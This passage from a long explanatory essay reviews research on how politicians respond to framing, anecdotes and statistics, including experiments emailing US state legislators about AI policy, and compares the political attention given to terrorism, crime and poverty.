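For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The disease experiment included 154 politicians, and the others included between 211 and 382 each. The figures in the table come from the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

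| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled on a disease programme described by lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Gambled on a disease programme described by deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a disappointing loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Kept whichever economic plan was current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum needed to wait two years, instead of getting $10 million in six months | $14.3m | $14.6m |

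The disease problem tests equivalence framing. People choose between saving some patients for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one, with the same outcomes described as either lives saved or deaths. The deaths wording made politicians 39 percentage points more likely to gamble, and citizens 35 points more likely. An official could therefore influence a minister's decision by rewording a briefing while keeping the figures the same.

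The loan result is less convincing evidence of bias. In the scenario, a $500 million programme had fallen either $50 million or $200 million short, and officials asked for another $100 million. Sheffer and colleagues took the politicians' greater support as a sign that they find it harder to abandon a losing investment. But the officials also forecast that the new money would come back in full and recover the shortfall, so anyone who trusted them had a good reason to vote yes. Politicians were also no keener to continue after a larger loss, with 81% in support when the shortfall was $200 million and 86% when it was $50 million.

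On average, politicians demanded about the same sum as citizens to wait for a better community centre, despite their reputation for impatience, a trait that would be bad for prevention. They also seem to have answered more carefully, since about 30% of them gave inconsistent answers to the series of questions about waiting, compared with half of the citizens.

Some participants read versions that added political pressure. In one, the vote on the loans came a month before an election and reporters were asking for an answer. Across the three countries, this pressure made no significant difference to politicians in any of the four experiments. Mentioning an election didn't make politicians with vulnerable seats significantly less patient either. These results give little support to the electoral explanation, though mentioning a hypothetical election may add little pressure for politicians who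 already think about elections every day.

### Numbers and stories

In a survey experiment, 211 Dutch local councillors were insensitive to the scale of a problem, as donors have been in other studies. Some councillors read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their municipality, and others read that 53 were. Both groups considered the problem about equally important and gave it similar budgets. Yet when the researchers asked them directly, councillors thought the number should affect the budget. This inconsistency is a reason for legislatures to compare hazards side by side.

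The councillors also judged an earthquake in Groningen, a Dutch province where earthquakes were already a political issue, to be more likely than a natural disaster of any kind in the eastern half of the country. This is impossible if the eastern half includes Groningen, as the researchers assumed, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. In another scenario, a vivid detail did not mislead the councillors. They correctly judged their municipality less likely to make national headlines because of a terrorist attack than for any reason at all.

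Politicians also seem to respond to anecdotes much as the public does. Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, surveyed 300 elected officials and 1,325 citizens in Chile. When officials assessed a public service, one person's experience influenced them more than statistics did, and they remembered it better. The effects were about the same size among citizens. Cruz points out that the people whose stories reach politicians are rarely typical, because wealthy and well-connected citizens are more likely to get in touch.

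On the other hand, politicians often choose statistics when they decide what to read. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* describes a field experiment in which more than 6,000 Danish candidates received an email offering a report. The emails highlighted statistics on social problems, public opinion, news stories or the priorities of rival parties. Candidates were most likely to open the report when the email highlighted statistics (26.9%) or public opinion (26.5%), according to *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*

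These findings are compatible, since someone may look for statistics and still give more weight to an anecdote when they have both. In interviews, Danish politicians said they tended to learn of problems from citizens and then turned to statistics to understand them. This puts Hazard B at a disadvantage because it has no victims yet, so no constituent will write in about it and prompt a politician to look up the figures.

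### Evidence that conflicts with beliefs

Better statistics may not help if they point to an unwelcome conclusion. Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* describes a survey that asked 954 Danish local politicians to interpret information such as parents' satisfaction ratings. Many had strong views on whether public or private providers were better. They tended to reject evidence that contradicted those views, and more evidence could make them more stubborn.

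*Motivated reasoning and policy information* tested whether having to justify a judgment encourages Danish local politicians and members of the public to think harder, and found the politicians more resistant to correction. This is evidence against the idea that accountability makes politicians less biased than voters. Politicians may be more open to correction about a new hazard, because few have a settled opinion about it, but most already have opinions about regulation.

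Evidence from the United States is more encouraging. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state on bills before them. He randomly assigned the information each legislator received and then measured their positions on the bills, which are closer to policy than survey answers are. Legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues and followed when those colleagues changed their minds. An expert on an obscure hazard may therefore need to convince only a few specialists in a legislature, at least on issues where the parties have no firm position.

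### Emails about AI to state legislators

The largest experiment on how politicians respond to messages about AI took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI policy that December.

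Each office was randomly sent one of six versions of an email. The email contained a narrative, expert information or, in the control versions, only some background on the think tank. Each type had a version with an economic frame, which stressed international competition, and a version with an ethical frame. One narrative was about rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The expert versions gave neutral facts and linked to fact sheets.

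Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and narratives increased it by 34%, though Schiff and Schiff put the narrative effect at 30% in a later article for the London School of Economics. The difference between narratives and expert information was not significant. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one among both Republicans and Democrats.

These percentages are relative increases. If 10% of offices had engaged with the control email, 12.8% would have engaged with the expert information and 13.4% with the narrative. "Engagement" meant clicking on a link or registering for or attending the webinar, not sponsoring or voting for a bill, and in some offices a member of staff may have done the clicking. Part of the increase may also have come from the links themselves, because the control email linked only to an organisation's home page, which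 is less inviting than a story or a fact sheet.

The result suggests that politicians will engage with a technical subject even without a story. It also suggests that stories don't put serious people off, though experts commonly think they do. Offices in states with no AI laws were more responsive than others, so unfamiliarity did not make legislators ignore the subject. But Williams's arrest had already happened, and nobody tested an email about a disaster that might never occur.

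### Presidents and films

Two popular stories suggest that fiction can move the most powerful politicians. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells one of them in his book *Dark Territory* (2016). Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

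If Kaplan's account is accurate, the film got the president's attention and prompted him to ask a question. The directive might still have come without the film, perhaps later. Specialists had been warning about the security of such computers since the 1960s. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and Congress held hearings.

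The story about Joe Biden is weaker. In October 2023 his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that month. But in May he had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies, and in July, when the film opened, the White House announced it was already drafting an order. Reed also said Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. The film may have added to his concern, but it can't have prompted his administration to start working on AI.

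People remember these two films because government action followed. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and people rarely discuss the ones that led to no action. It is also hard to separate the effect of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, from everything else that influenced him.

### Whose attention politicians follow

Politicians could also neglect abstract risks because they follow the public, which neglects them too. Schiff (2024) tested whether public discussion of AI led discussion in Congress in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 articles from the *New York Times*.

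Members of Congress posted about 6.7 tweets on AI in an average week. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, they posted about 1.5 more, an increase of 22%. With a similar rise in congressional tweeting, public tweets increased by only 2%, which suggests that the influence ran mainly from the public to Congress. A second model, which used tweets from the previous two weeks, gave similar results. Still, some outside event could have caught the public's attention first and Congress's soon afterwards.

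Schiff then divided the messages by frame. Public discussion of innovation and the economy predicted similar discussion in Congress, but public discussion of ethics or international competition did not. He concluded that the public influenced how politicians framed AI only on its economic side. That restriction to economics is less certain than the rest of his conclusion, because the estimated effect was 20% for innovation and 13% for ethics, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimate for competition was much closer to zero, at 4%.

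Over the three years, ethics rose from almost none of the AI tweets by members of Congress to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Without a clear lead from the public, politicians must have taken up the subject for other reasons, perhaps because experts and campaigners pressed them. However, "the public" here means people who tweet about AI, a minority more interested in the subject than typical voters.

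A larger project suggests that interested minorities matter on other issues too. *Bottom Up?* (2026) used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to study what US state legislators pay attention to. Legislators responded to members of the public in their states and to debates in Congress, and less to regional media. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the research, adds that among constituents, partisans who follow state politics closely had the most influence. Presidents and national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had little influence.

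If legislators mainly follow engaged constituents, a few thousand persistent people could still draw their attention to an issue that hardly anyone names in Gallup's poll. However, tweeting about an issue takes even less effort than holding a hearing on it, and none of this research shows that budgets follow the same pattern.

### How AI became partisan

Legislators also take cues from their parties, which can change how they respond to the same danger. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those they contacted replied, and those interested in AI were probably overrepresented.

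Among those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed much more about remedies and particular uses of AI. Some 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

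Jacobson and colleagues also followed several AI laws through state legislatures. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. After opponents objected, the supporters argued instead that nobody could see how the software worked, and they dropped the bill's requirement to show that it was free of bias. The bill passed unanimously. A trade group for the bail industry, which stood to lose business to the software, had helped draft the bill.

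In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, but a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support. Six academics testified for the 2022 bill, while none had testified on the 2021 bill.

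In these cases, describing the danger vaguely made agreement easier. Legislators from both parties could worry about a "black box", but a specific harm such as racial discrimination reminded them of an existing argument between them. This complicates the advice to make abstract risks concrete, because a concrete example may attract attention and also lead one party to oppose the bill. However, the agreement did not always last once legislators had to choose a remedy, and some of it may only have been agreement on weak rules.

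Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases can't show how often party conflict stopped a bill altogether.

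## Terrorism, crime and poverty compared

Terrorism, crime and poverty all have victims whom a reporter can interview, so none of them is an abstract risk. If governments responded only to concrete harm, poverty would get the most attention, because it harms the most people. Comparing the three therefore helps separate vividness from other things that win attention, such as a culprit to blame or voters who feel at risk. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

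### Deaths and headlines

*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) examines 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023 and counts the articles that mentioned each one in the New York Times, in the Washington Post and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people, yet its share of coverage in the New York Times was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. The ratio for homicide was 43. The other two outlets covered much the same causes, despite their different politics.

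Working backwards from those ratios, terrorism took up about 12% of the newspaper's coverage of the 15 causes, and homicide about 40%.

The ratio for terrorism overstates the mismatch between coverage and deaths. It counts only American deaths, while many of the articles probably concerned attacks abroad, above all Hamas's attack on Israel that October. It also relies on a single year with few deaths. Spreading the nearly 3,000 deaths of 11 September 2001 over the years from 2001 to 2023 adds about 130 a year to the 16 and lowers the ratio to about 2,000, which is still a huge mismatch.

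Our World in Data suggests that common causes of death get little coverage because they aren't new. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, so the headline would be the same every day. Murders also happen daily, but they still make the news because each one is a separate event with its own story. FBI data for 2025, reported in Fox News' *FBI reports largest drop in violent crime and murder since 1937* (2026), show one murder every 37.3 minutes, or about 39 a day.

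Accidents, like murders and bombings, are separate events and often violent. They made up 7.8% of the deaths and about 10% of the New York Times's coverage, which is roughly proportionate. The obvious difference is that murders and bombings are intentional. Reporters can also follow the search for the culprit, the arrest and the trial, which keeps the story going. But this comparison covers only a few causes of death, and audiences may simply find crime more entertaining, as the popularity of true-crime podcasts suggests.

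### Public fear and new laws after 2001

The attacks of September 2001 show how public opinion can shift when something like Hazard B strikes. Before the attacks, Gallup usually found that fewer than 0.5% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. A month afterwards, 46% did. Within seven weeks of the attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, and the following year it created the Department of Homeland Security.

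The share of Americans who name terrorism as their top concern has since returned to where it started, at under 1% in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). Broader concern about terrorism has lasted much longer. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports that 38% of adults called international terrorism a very big problem in April, up from 26% five years earlier.

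The increase in spending also lasted. By 2009, the federal government was spending $50 billion a year more on homeland security than in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. Adding $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments brings the increase to $75 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart (2011) report these figures in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, where they ask whether the extra money was worth it.

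### What the extra security would have to prevent

Mueller and Stewart calculated the yearly benefit of the extra spending as

benefit = (attacks expected each year without it) × (loss per attack) × (reduction in risk)

They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percentage points, which they considered a very generous estimate. An attack like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010 might cause $100 million of damage, so cutting the risk of one such attack by 45 percentage points would be worth $45 million. Dividing $75 billion by $45 million shows that 1,667 such attacks would have to be coming every year for the spending to pay for itself. The table applies the same calculation to larger attacks.

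| Scale of attack | Loss | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Times Square car bomb | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | One every 14 months |
| Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | $5 trillion | One every 30 years |

One reply is that attacks are rare because the spending works. Mueller and Stewart answer that it would have to prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year to justify itself, and that all the plots exposed since 2001 would have killed far fewer people even if every one had succeeded. But a list of exposed plots leaves out people whom the new security deterred. A better answer is that Britain, Canada and Australia spent proportionally less than half as much, and none of them suffered an attack on the scale of 2001, let alone one every 14 months.

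The other reply is that ordinary attacks are irrelevant because the money protects against a catastrophe. This argument is stronger, and the table understates it because it considers each size of attack separately. Suppose that without the extra spending there would be one London-sized attack a year, an attack the size of 11 September every ten years and a 1% yearly chance of a nuclear bomb. Cutting all three risks by 45% would be worth about $34 billion a year, less than half the cost. If the yearly chance of a nuclear bomb were 3%, the benefit would be about $79 billion, and the spending would be worthwhile.

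So the verdict depends almost entirely on a probability nobody knows, as it does with many abstract risks. It also depends on whether airport screening and concrete barriers make a nuclear attack 45% less likely, which is hard to believe. Mueller and Stewart say that anyone who fears nuclear terrorism should spend the money specifically on preventing it.

Counting only lives leads to a similar conclusion. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) cites a study for the Department of Homeland Security that valued a life saved at about $15 million. At that value, the $72 billion spent in 2016 would have had to prevent 4,800 deaths to break even. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since the 2001 attacks.

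The cost-benefit estimates are a stronger argument against counterterrorism spending than critics' frequent observation that more Americans drown in bathtubs than are killed by terrorists. Unlike bathtubs, terrorists can kill 3,000 people in one morning and adapt to security measures. A risk that is tiny for each person can also be a disaster for a country. The New Republic's *Overblown*, a review of an earlier book by Mueller, calculates that an attack as large as that of 2001 every three months for five years would give each American a 0.02% chance of being killed. Those attacks would kill about 60,000 people in total.

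### How officials neglected probability

The Department of Homeland Security sometimes chose which sites to protect using a formula that built in probability neglect. It scored a site's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack on an 80-point scale and the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale, then added the two scores. A site that would be catastrophic to lose but that nobody would ever attack could score 80 + 0 = 80, ranking above a less important site that was certain to be attacked, which might score 50 + 20 = 70. Calculating expected harm requires multiplying the two scores, which would give the first site zero.

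Officials may have had good political reasons not to examine the odds of an attack too closely. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who pointed out that a politician who supports more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. A politician who wants to spend less will be blamed for any attack that follows.

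This reverses the usual incentive against prevention. The reason may be that voters remembered one attack and expected another, so they would have seen a second as a failure of government. Officials working on Hazard B would not fear being blamed in this way before a first disaster.

Politicians may also overestimate the danger to their careers. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, Reagan made some speeches and withdrew the troops, and he won re-election easily the next year. But most of Mueller and Stewart's examples of restraint by American presidents date from before 2001 or concern attacks abroad, so they are weaker evidence of how voters would have judged a president who cut airport security in 2003.

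### Terrorism and climate change

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asked why the United States had acted so aggressively against terrorism and done so little about climate change. By then, the Iraq war had cost the country more than economists expected it to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the greenhouse gas treaty it had refused to ratify.

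According to Sunstein, Americans made a rough cost-benefit judgment about both terrorism and climate change. They expected fighting terrorism to bring large benefits soon at an acceptable cost, and they expected cutting emissions to cost a lot and do little for Americans in the near future. He argues that psychology distorted both judgments. The 2001 attacks were easy to recall, aroused outrage against an identifiable enemy, and frightened people into neglecting the probability of another attack. Climate change had no comparable event or enemy, and people gave little weight to harm decades away.

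Part of the judgment was accurate, though. Most of the benefit of American emissions cuts goes to other countries and later generations, and one country's cuts achieve little unless others join in. Someone with perfect knowledge who cared mainly about living Americans might also have put terrorism first. Fossil fuel industries also fought climate policy, while no industry lobbied for weaker airport security. Sunstein compares only two risks, which differ in all these ways, so his comparison can't establish how much of the difference in response was due to psychology.

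He predicted that Americans would support major action on climate change only if they thought it was cheap, or if new information, perhaps from a dramatic incident, persuaded them that they would benefit fairly soon. The climate law Congress passed in 2022 fits the first condition because it relied on subsidies and did not tax carbon.

### Beliefs about crime

Crime falls between a catastrophe and a chronic problem, because it kills every day but a single murder can become national news. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, a majority of Americans said there was more crime than a year earlier, although violent crime fell substantially over the period. An analysis by the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, found that an average of 69% of people gave this answer between 2005 and 2024, according to News From The States.

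Public beliefs about crime have recently moved closer to the recorded figures. According to FBI data reported in ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026), homicides fell by 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956, and violent crime as a whole fell by 9.3%. The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that violence other than simple assault fell by 25% in a national survey that includes unreported crimes. The decline therefore does not only reflect fewer people calling the police. The same article reports that 46% of adults in Gallup's October 2026 poll thought crime had risen nationally, compared with 77% in 2023.

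Much of that change followed a change of president. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that 90% of Republicans said crime was rising in 2024, under Biden, but just over half said so a year later, under Trump. Democrats became slightly more likely to say it was rising. Crime was falling in both years, so people's answers apparently depend partly on who is president.

People also think crime is worse nationally than in their own area. Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions* describes an October poll in which 49% said crime was an extremely or very serious problem nationally and 12% said the same of their own area. The average gap over 25 years was 43 percentage points. Since people learn about local crime partly from experience and about national crime almost entirely from the media and politicians, this suggests that coverage makes crime seem worse. Our World in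 Data also cites a survey in which 33% of those who often followed local crime news were highly concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. This is weaker evidence, because people in dangerous neighbourhoods have more reason to follow the news.

People do not worry most about the most vivid crimes. In the October 2026 poll, seven in ten worried at least occasionally about identity theft and 22% about being murdered. These worries are quite proportionate, as identity theft is far more common, but legislators have not named any famous laws after its victims.

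### Polly Klaas and three strikes

In June 1992 two men tried to snatch the handbag of Kimber Reynolds, an 18-year-old in Fresno, California, and one shot her dead. Both men had criminal records. Her father, Mike Reynolds, worked with lawyers and judges to draft what became known as the "three strikes" law. Anyone with one serious or violent conviction would get double the normal sentence for a new felony, and anyone with two would get at least 25 years to life. Two state legislators introduced the bill in March 1993, but a committee rejected it in April.

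Reynolds then tried to put the measure on the ballot but struggled to collect enough signatures. That October a man with a knife kidnapped 12-year-old Polly Klaas from a slumber party at her home in Petaluma. Thousands of volunteers searched for her, and the case became national news. In early December the police found her body and charged Richard Allen Davis, who had left prison on parole that summer and had earlier convictions for kidnapping.

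The signatures now came in quickly. In January 1994 more than a third of Americans named crime the country's most important problem, up from under a tenth a year before, even though violent crime had begun to fall. The legislature passed the bill that Reynolds had written, and Governor Pete Wilson, who faced re-election in November, signed it on 7 March. Voters approved a nearly identical ballot measure that autumn with 72% of the vote.

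The two murders make an unusually good comparison because the proposal was the same both times. Kimber Reynolds was an identified victim with a determined father, but legislators still rejected the bill, so an identified victim was not enough. Polly Klaas's case got much more publicity because she was missing for two months and nobody knew how the case would end. It also came in the year before an election. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was already in the policy stream when the problem and politics streams joined it.

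California's three strikes law had causes other than Polly Klaas's death. Voters in Washington state had passed their own three strikes law in November 1993, before anyone knew she was dead, and about half of the states had one by the end of 1995. The union for California's prison guards and the National Rifle Association helped pay for the California campaign. Without her death, California might well have passed a similar law a little later, though perhaps a narrower one.

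A law inspired by one terrible case can cover many that are very different. Davis was a violent offender, and the new law would probably have kept him in prison. But the third strike could be any felony, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a man who had stolen three golf clubs. Polly's father, Marc Klaas, had turned against the measure before the 1994 vote because it covered nonviolent crimes. In 2012 Californians voted to limit most third strikes to serious or violent crimes.

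### Laws that carry a victim's name

Many other laws are named after a victim, though California's was not named after Polly Klaas. The best known is Megan's Law, which required the authorities to tell communities about convicted sex offenders. New Jersey passed it in October 1994, three months after a neighbour with two convictions for sex offences murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka. Congress passed a federal version in 1996.

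Naming a bill after a dead child might increase public support for it or make legislators afraid to vote against it. There is little direct evidence on public support, but the earlier experiments on identified victims and policy suggest that any effect is small. A proper test would show people the same bills with and without the names, and include some badly designed bills. Existing named laws can't settle the question, since a bill usually gets a name because a grieving family is already campaigning for it, and the campaign could win support without the name.

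The second effect is more plausible, though just as hard to measure. A legislator who opposes "Megan's Law" has to explain the vote to Megan's parents, perhaps on television. Fear of having to do that could affect legislators' votes even if the name had no influence on the average voter.

In *Where is Latisha's Law?* (2017), the criminologists Teresa Kulig and Francis Cullen examined American crime laws named after victims and found that the victims were overwhelmingly white, although Black Americans are much more likely to be murdered. The children who represent crime in politics are therefore quite different from its typical victims. This matters for poverty too, because it suggests that a specific victim attracts attention mainly when influential voters can imagine the victim as their own child.

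### How much attention poverty gets

The official count put 35.9 million Americans, about one in ten, in poverty in 2024. David Brady and colleagues estimated in 2023 that poverty was associated with about 183,000 deaths in 2019 among people aged 15 and over, roughly 13 times the number of murders in 2025. Poverty may not have caused all of those deaths, because ill health can also make people poor, but even a tenth of them would exceed the number of murders in 2025.

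Poverty gets more attention than is often claimed. In July 2026, 6% of Americans told Gallup that poverty, hunger or homelessness was the country's most important problem, compared with 2% for crime and 1% for terrorism. In Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026), hunger and homelessness ranked in the top half of 16 worries, above crime and terrorism. The federal government also spends a lot on poor people, including about $100 billion on food stamps in 2024, more than the post-2001 increase in security spending.

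Poverty gets little attention relative to its toll, and it lacks the sudden attention that produces new laws. Congress created the food stamp programme in 1964 and Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, in 1965. Much anti-poverty spending still goes through programmes of that age. Poverty was on neither the list of national problems nor the list of election issues that Pew Research Center used in 2026. Pollsters tend to ask about whatever politicians are arguing over, so its absence is a small sign that poverty is low on the political agenda.

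Three explanations are common. Chronic harm isn't news, people blame the poor for their poverty, and poor people have little political weight.

### Famine and chronic hunger

The best evidence on chronic harm concerns hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared India and China. India had no major famine after independence in 1947, while China had one of the worst in history between 1958 and 1961, which killed almost 30 million people by the estimate Drèze and Sen used.

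They argue that democracy and a free press protected India. When a harvest failed, newspapers reported on starving villagers, opposition parties attacked the government, and ministers organised relief to keep their jobs. During a severe drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the authorities employed almost five million people on public works so that they could afford food. China's leaders faced no opposition or independent newspapers, and local officials were afraid to report bad harvests, so the government kept its disastrous policies for three years.

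But the same press and elections did much less to reduce ordinary undernourishment and disease. By the mid-1980s, India's death rate was 12 per 1,000 people a year and China's was 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference amounts to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, as many extra people died in India every eight years as had died in China's famine. These deaths were spread across every district and month, so they never became a news story.

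Famine and chronic hunger in India offer a close to ideal comparison for studying what makes harm newsworthy, because the victims were often the same people, with the same poverty and the same few votes. Their political weight and the blame attached to them can't have changed much from one year to the next, yet a sudden crisis got a response that chronic hunger did not. Some of the contrast may arise because relief for a single bad harvest is cheaper and simpler than ending undernourishment.

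China's government, however, brought down ordinary death rates without a free press or elections, by providing basic health care and distributing food. Governments can therefore act on a chronic harm because the public pays attention to it or because leaders decide to act for their own reasons.

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) tested the role of the press more formally in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*. They compared how much food 16 Indian state governments distributed when harvests fell between 1958 and 1992. A 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% increase in public food distribution in states with median newspaper circulation, and a 2.3% increase in states at the 75th percentile. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the pattern, which makes sense if they carried news between rural voters and state politicians. State governments also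 responded more when elections were more competitive.

States with many newspaper readers may differ in other ways, such as having better-organised voters, although Besley and Burgess allowed for lasting differences between states. Their findings match the evidence that news coverage increases American disaster relief. But both sets of findings concern sudden events, such as failed harvests, which are much easier for newspapers to report than the continuing hunger of millions of people.

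Constant harm can stay in the news if it comes in separate episodes, as homicide does. Poverty seldom produces such episodes. It contributes to deaths that doctors record as heart disease or diabetes, not as poverty.

### Blaming the poor

When the media do show a poor person, viewers may blame that person for being poor, as they did in Iyengar's experiments. Surveys also suggest that sympathy depends on the label. In 1984 the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, asked some people about spending on "assistance to the poor" and others about "welfare". About 64% said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while about 25% said it spent too little on welfare. The phrases don't mean exactly the same thing, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. "Welfare" apparently makes people think of those who could work but don't.

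Max Rose and Frank Baumgartner (2013) looked for the same thing in government budgets. For *Framing the Poor*, they classified newspaper stories about poverty from 1960 to 2008 by how the stories presented poor people. Some stressed misery and neglect, barriers such as a lack of jobs, or the danger of social disorder. Others presented the poor as lazy or as cheats. The first group dominated in the 1960s, when President Johnson declared his War on Poverty. Coverage later became much more hostile.

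Rose and Baumgartner then modelled spending on the poor using the severity of poverty, the size of the economy and the tone of news coverage. After accounting for poverty and the economy, they found that spending was more generous when stories presented the poor as deserving, and concluded that framing drives policy. The correlation is strong, but it rests on fewer than fifty yearly observations of variables that drifted slowly in the same direction, and many other changes in American politics would fit that pattern. Politicians also influence how newspapers frame poverty. Ronald Reagan told stories about a "welfare queen" in his 1976 campaign, so a rightward shift in politics could have changed both the coverage and the budgets.

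Blame helps to explain why a vivid case can increase demand for action on crime but may not on poverty. A photograph of a murdered girl increases demand for action against her killer, but a photograph of a poor man may lead viewers to ask why he doesn't get a job, and the more they learn about him, the more reasons they may find to blame him. A personal story could therefore help less than a statistic when people are ready to blame the victim.

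This explanation works badly for child poverty, because nobody holds children responsible for being poor. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased payments to families with children, and child poverty fell to a record low of 5.2% by the measure that counts government benefits. Congress let the increase expire, and in 2022 the rate rose to 12.4%, partly because other pandemic payments also ended. The policy was simple and its success was easy to measure, but it lapsed partly because critics said that paying parents who had no job would discourage work. Blaming parents can apparently reduce support for helping their children. But the payments also cost more than $100 billion a year, which some legislators considered too much regardless of their view of the parents.

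### Whose problem it is

Poor Americans vote less often than rich ones, give less money to candidates and rarely know a legislator. In July 2026, 11% of people with household incomes below $50,000 named poverty, hunger or homelessness as the top problem, compared with 4% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. An official who listens mainly to the second group will hear less about these problems. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), the political scientist Martin Gilens examined hundreds of proposed changes to American policy and found that when rich and poor people disagreed, outcomes reflected what the rich wanted and bore almost no relation to what the poor wanted. Critics reply that middle-income and rich people agree on most issues, so the rich may often get what they want because the majority wants it too.

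Older people are a useful comparison because they vote in large numbers. In 1959 they were the poorest age group in the United States, with about 35% below the official poverty line. Congress raised Social Security pensions several times in the following years, and by the 2000s their poverty rate was about 10%. Poverty among children, who can't vote, fell much less by the same measure. Pensioners also benefit from the belief that they have earned their payments, so the effects of blame and political weight are hard to separate.

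Crime is the main problem for this explanation. Its victims are disproportionately poor, and nearly a third of people earning under $50,000 worry about being murdered, compared with 13% of those earning $100,000 or more. If victims' political influence decided everything, legislators would neglect crime too. They may pay attention to it because it also frightens people who are unlikely to suffer it. A well-off parent in Petaluma could imagine losing a daughter as the Klaas family had, but few well-off parents expect to need food stamps. On this account, political attention depends on how many influential people feel at risk, and nearly everyone who flies or works in a city feels at risk from terrorism.

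None of the three explanations accounts for the whole record. The Indian comparison is the strongest evidence, and it supports the idea that attention follows sudden events. Blame and political weight better explain why American help for the poor has favoured the old over families without work. Hazard B would produce no events until it struck, a disadvantage it would share with poverty. But few people would blame its victims, and if it could kill rich and poor alike, the rich would feel exposed too.

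The table covers the United States. The news coverage figures are shares of the New York Times articles on the 15 causes of death, and the salience figures are from July 2026.

| | Terrorism | Crime | Poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | 16 deaths in 2023, nearly 3,000 in 2001 | About 14,100 murders in 2025 | 35.9 million poor people in 2024, with perhaps 183,000 linked deaths a year |
| News coverage | About 12% | About 40% (homicide) | Not counted as a cause of death |
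| Named as most important problem | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Spending or laws | $75 billion a year more in 2009 than in 2001 | Waves of state laws, such as three strikes | About $100 billion for food stamps in 2024, mostly older programmes |
| Victims | Strangers chosen at random | Often poor, though laws commemorate mostly white victims | Present everywhere, seldom in the news as individuals |
| Culprit | A deliberate enemy | An individual offender | None, or the poor themselves |
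| Political weight | Nearly everyone feels exposed | Victims have little, but worried voters have a lot | Low, except among pensioners |

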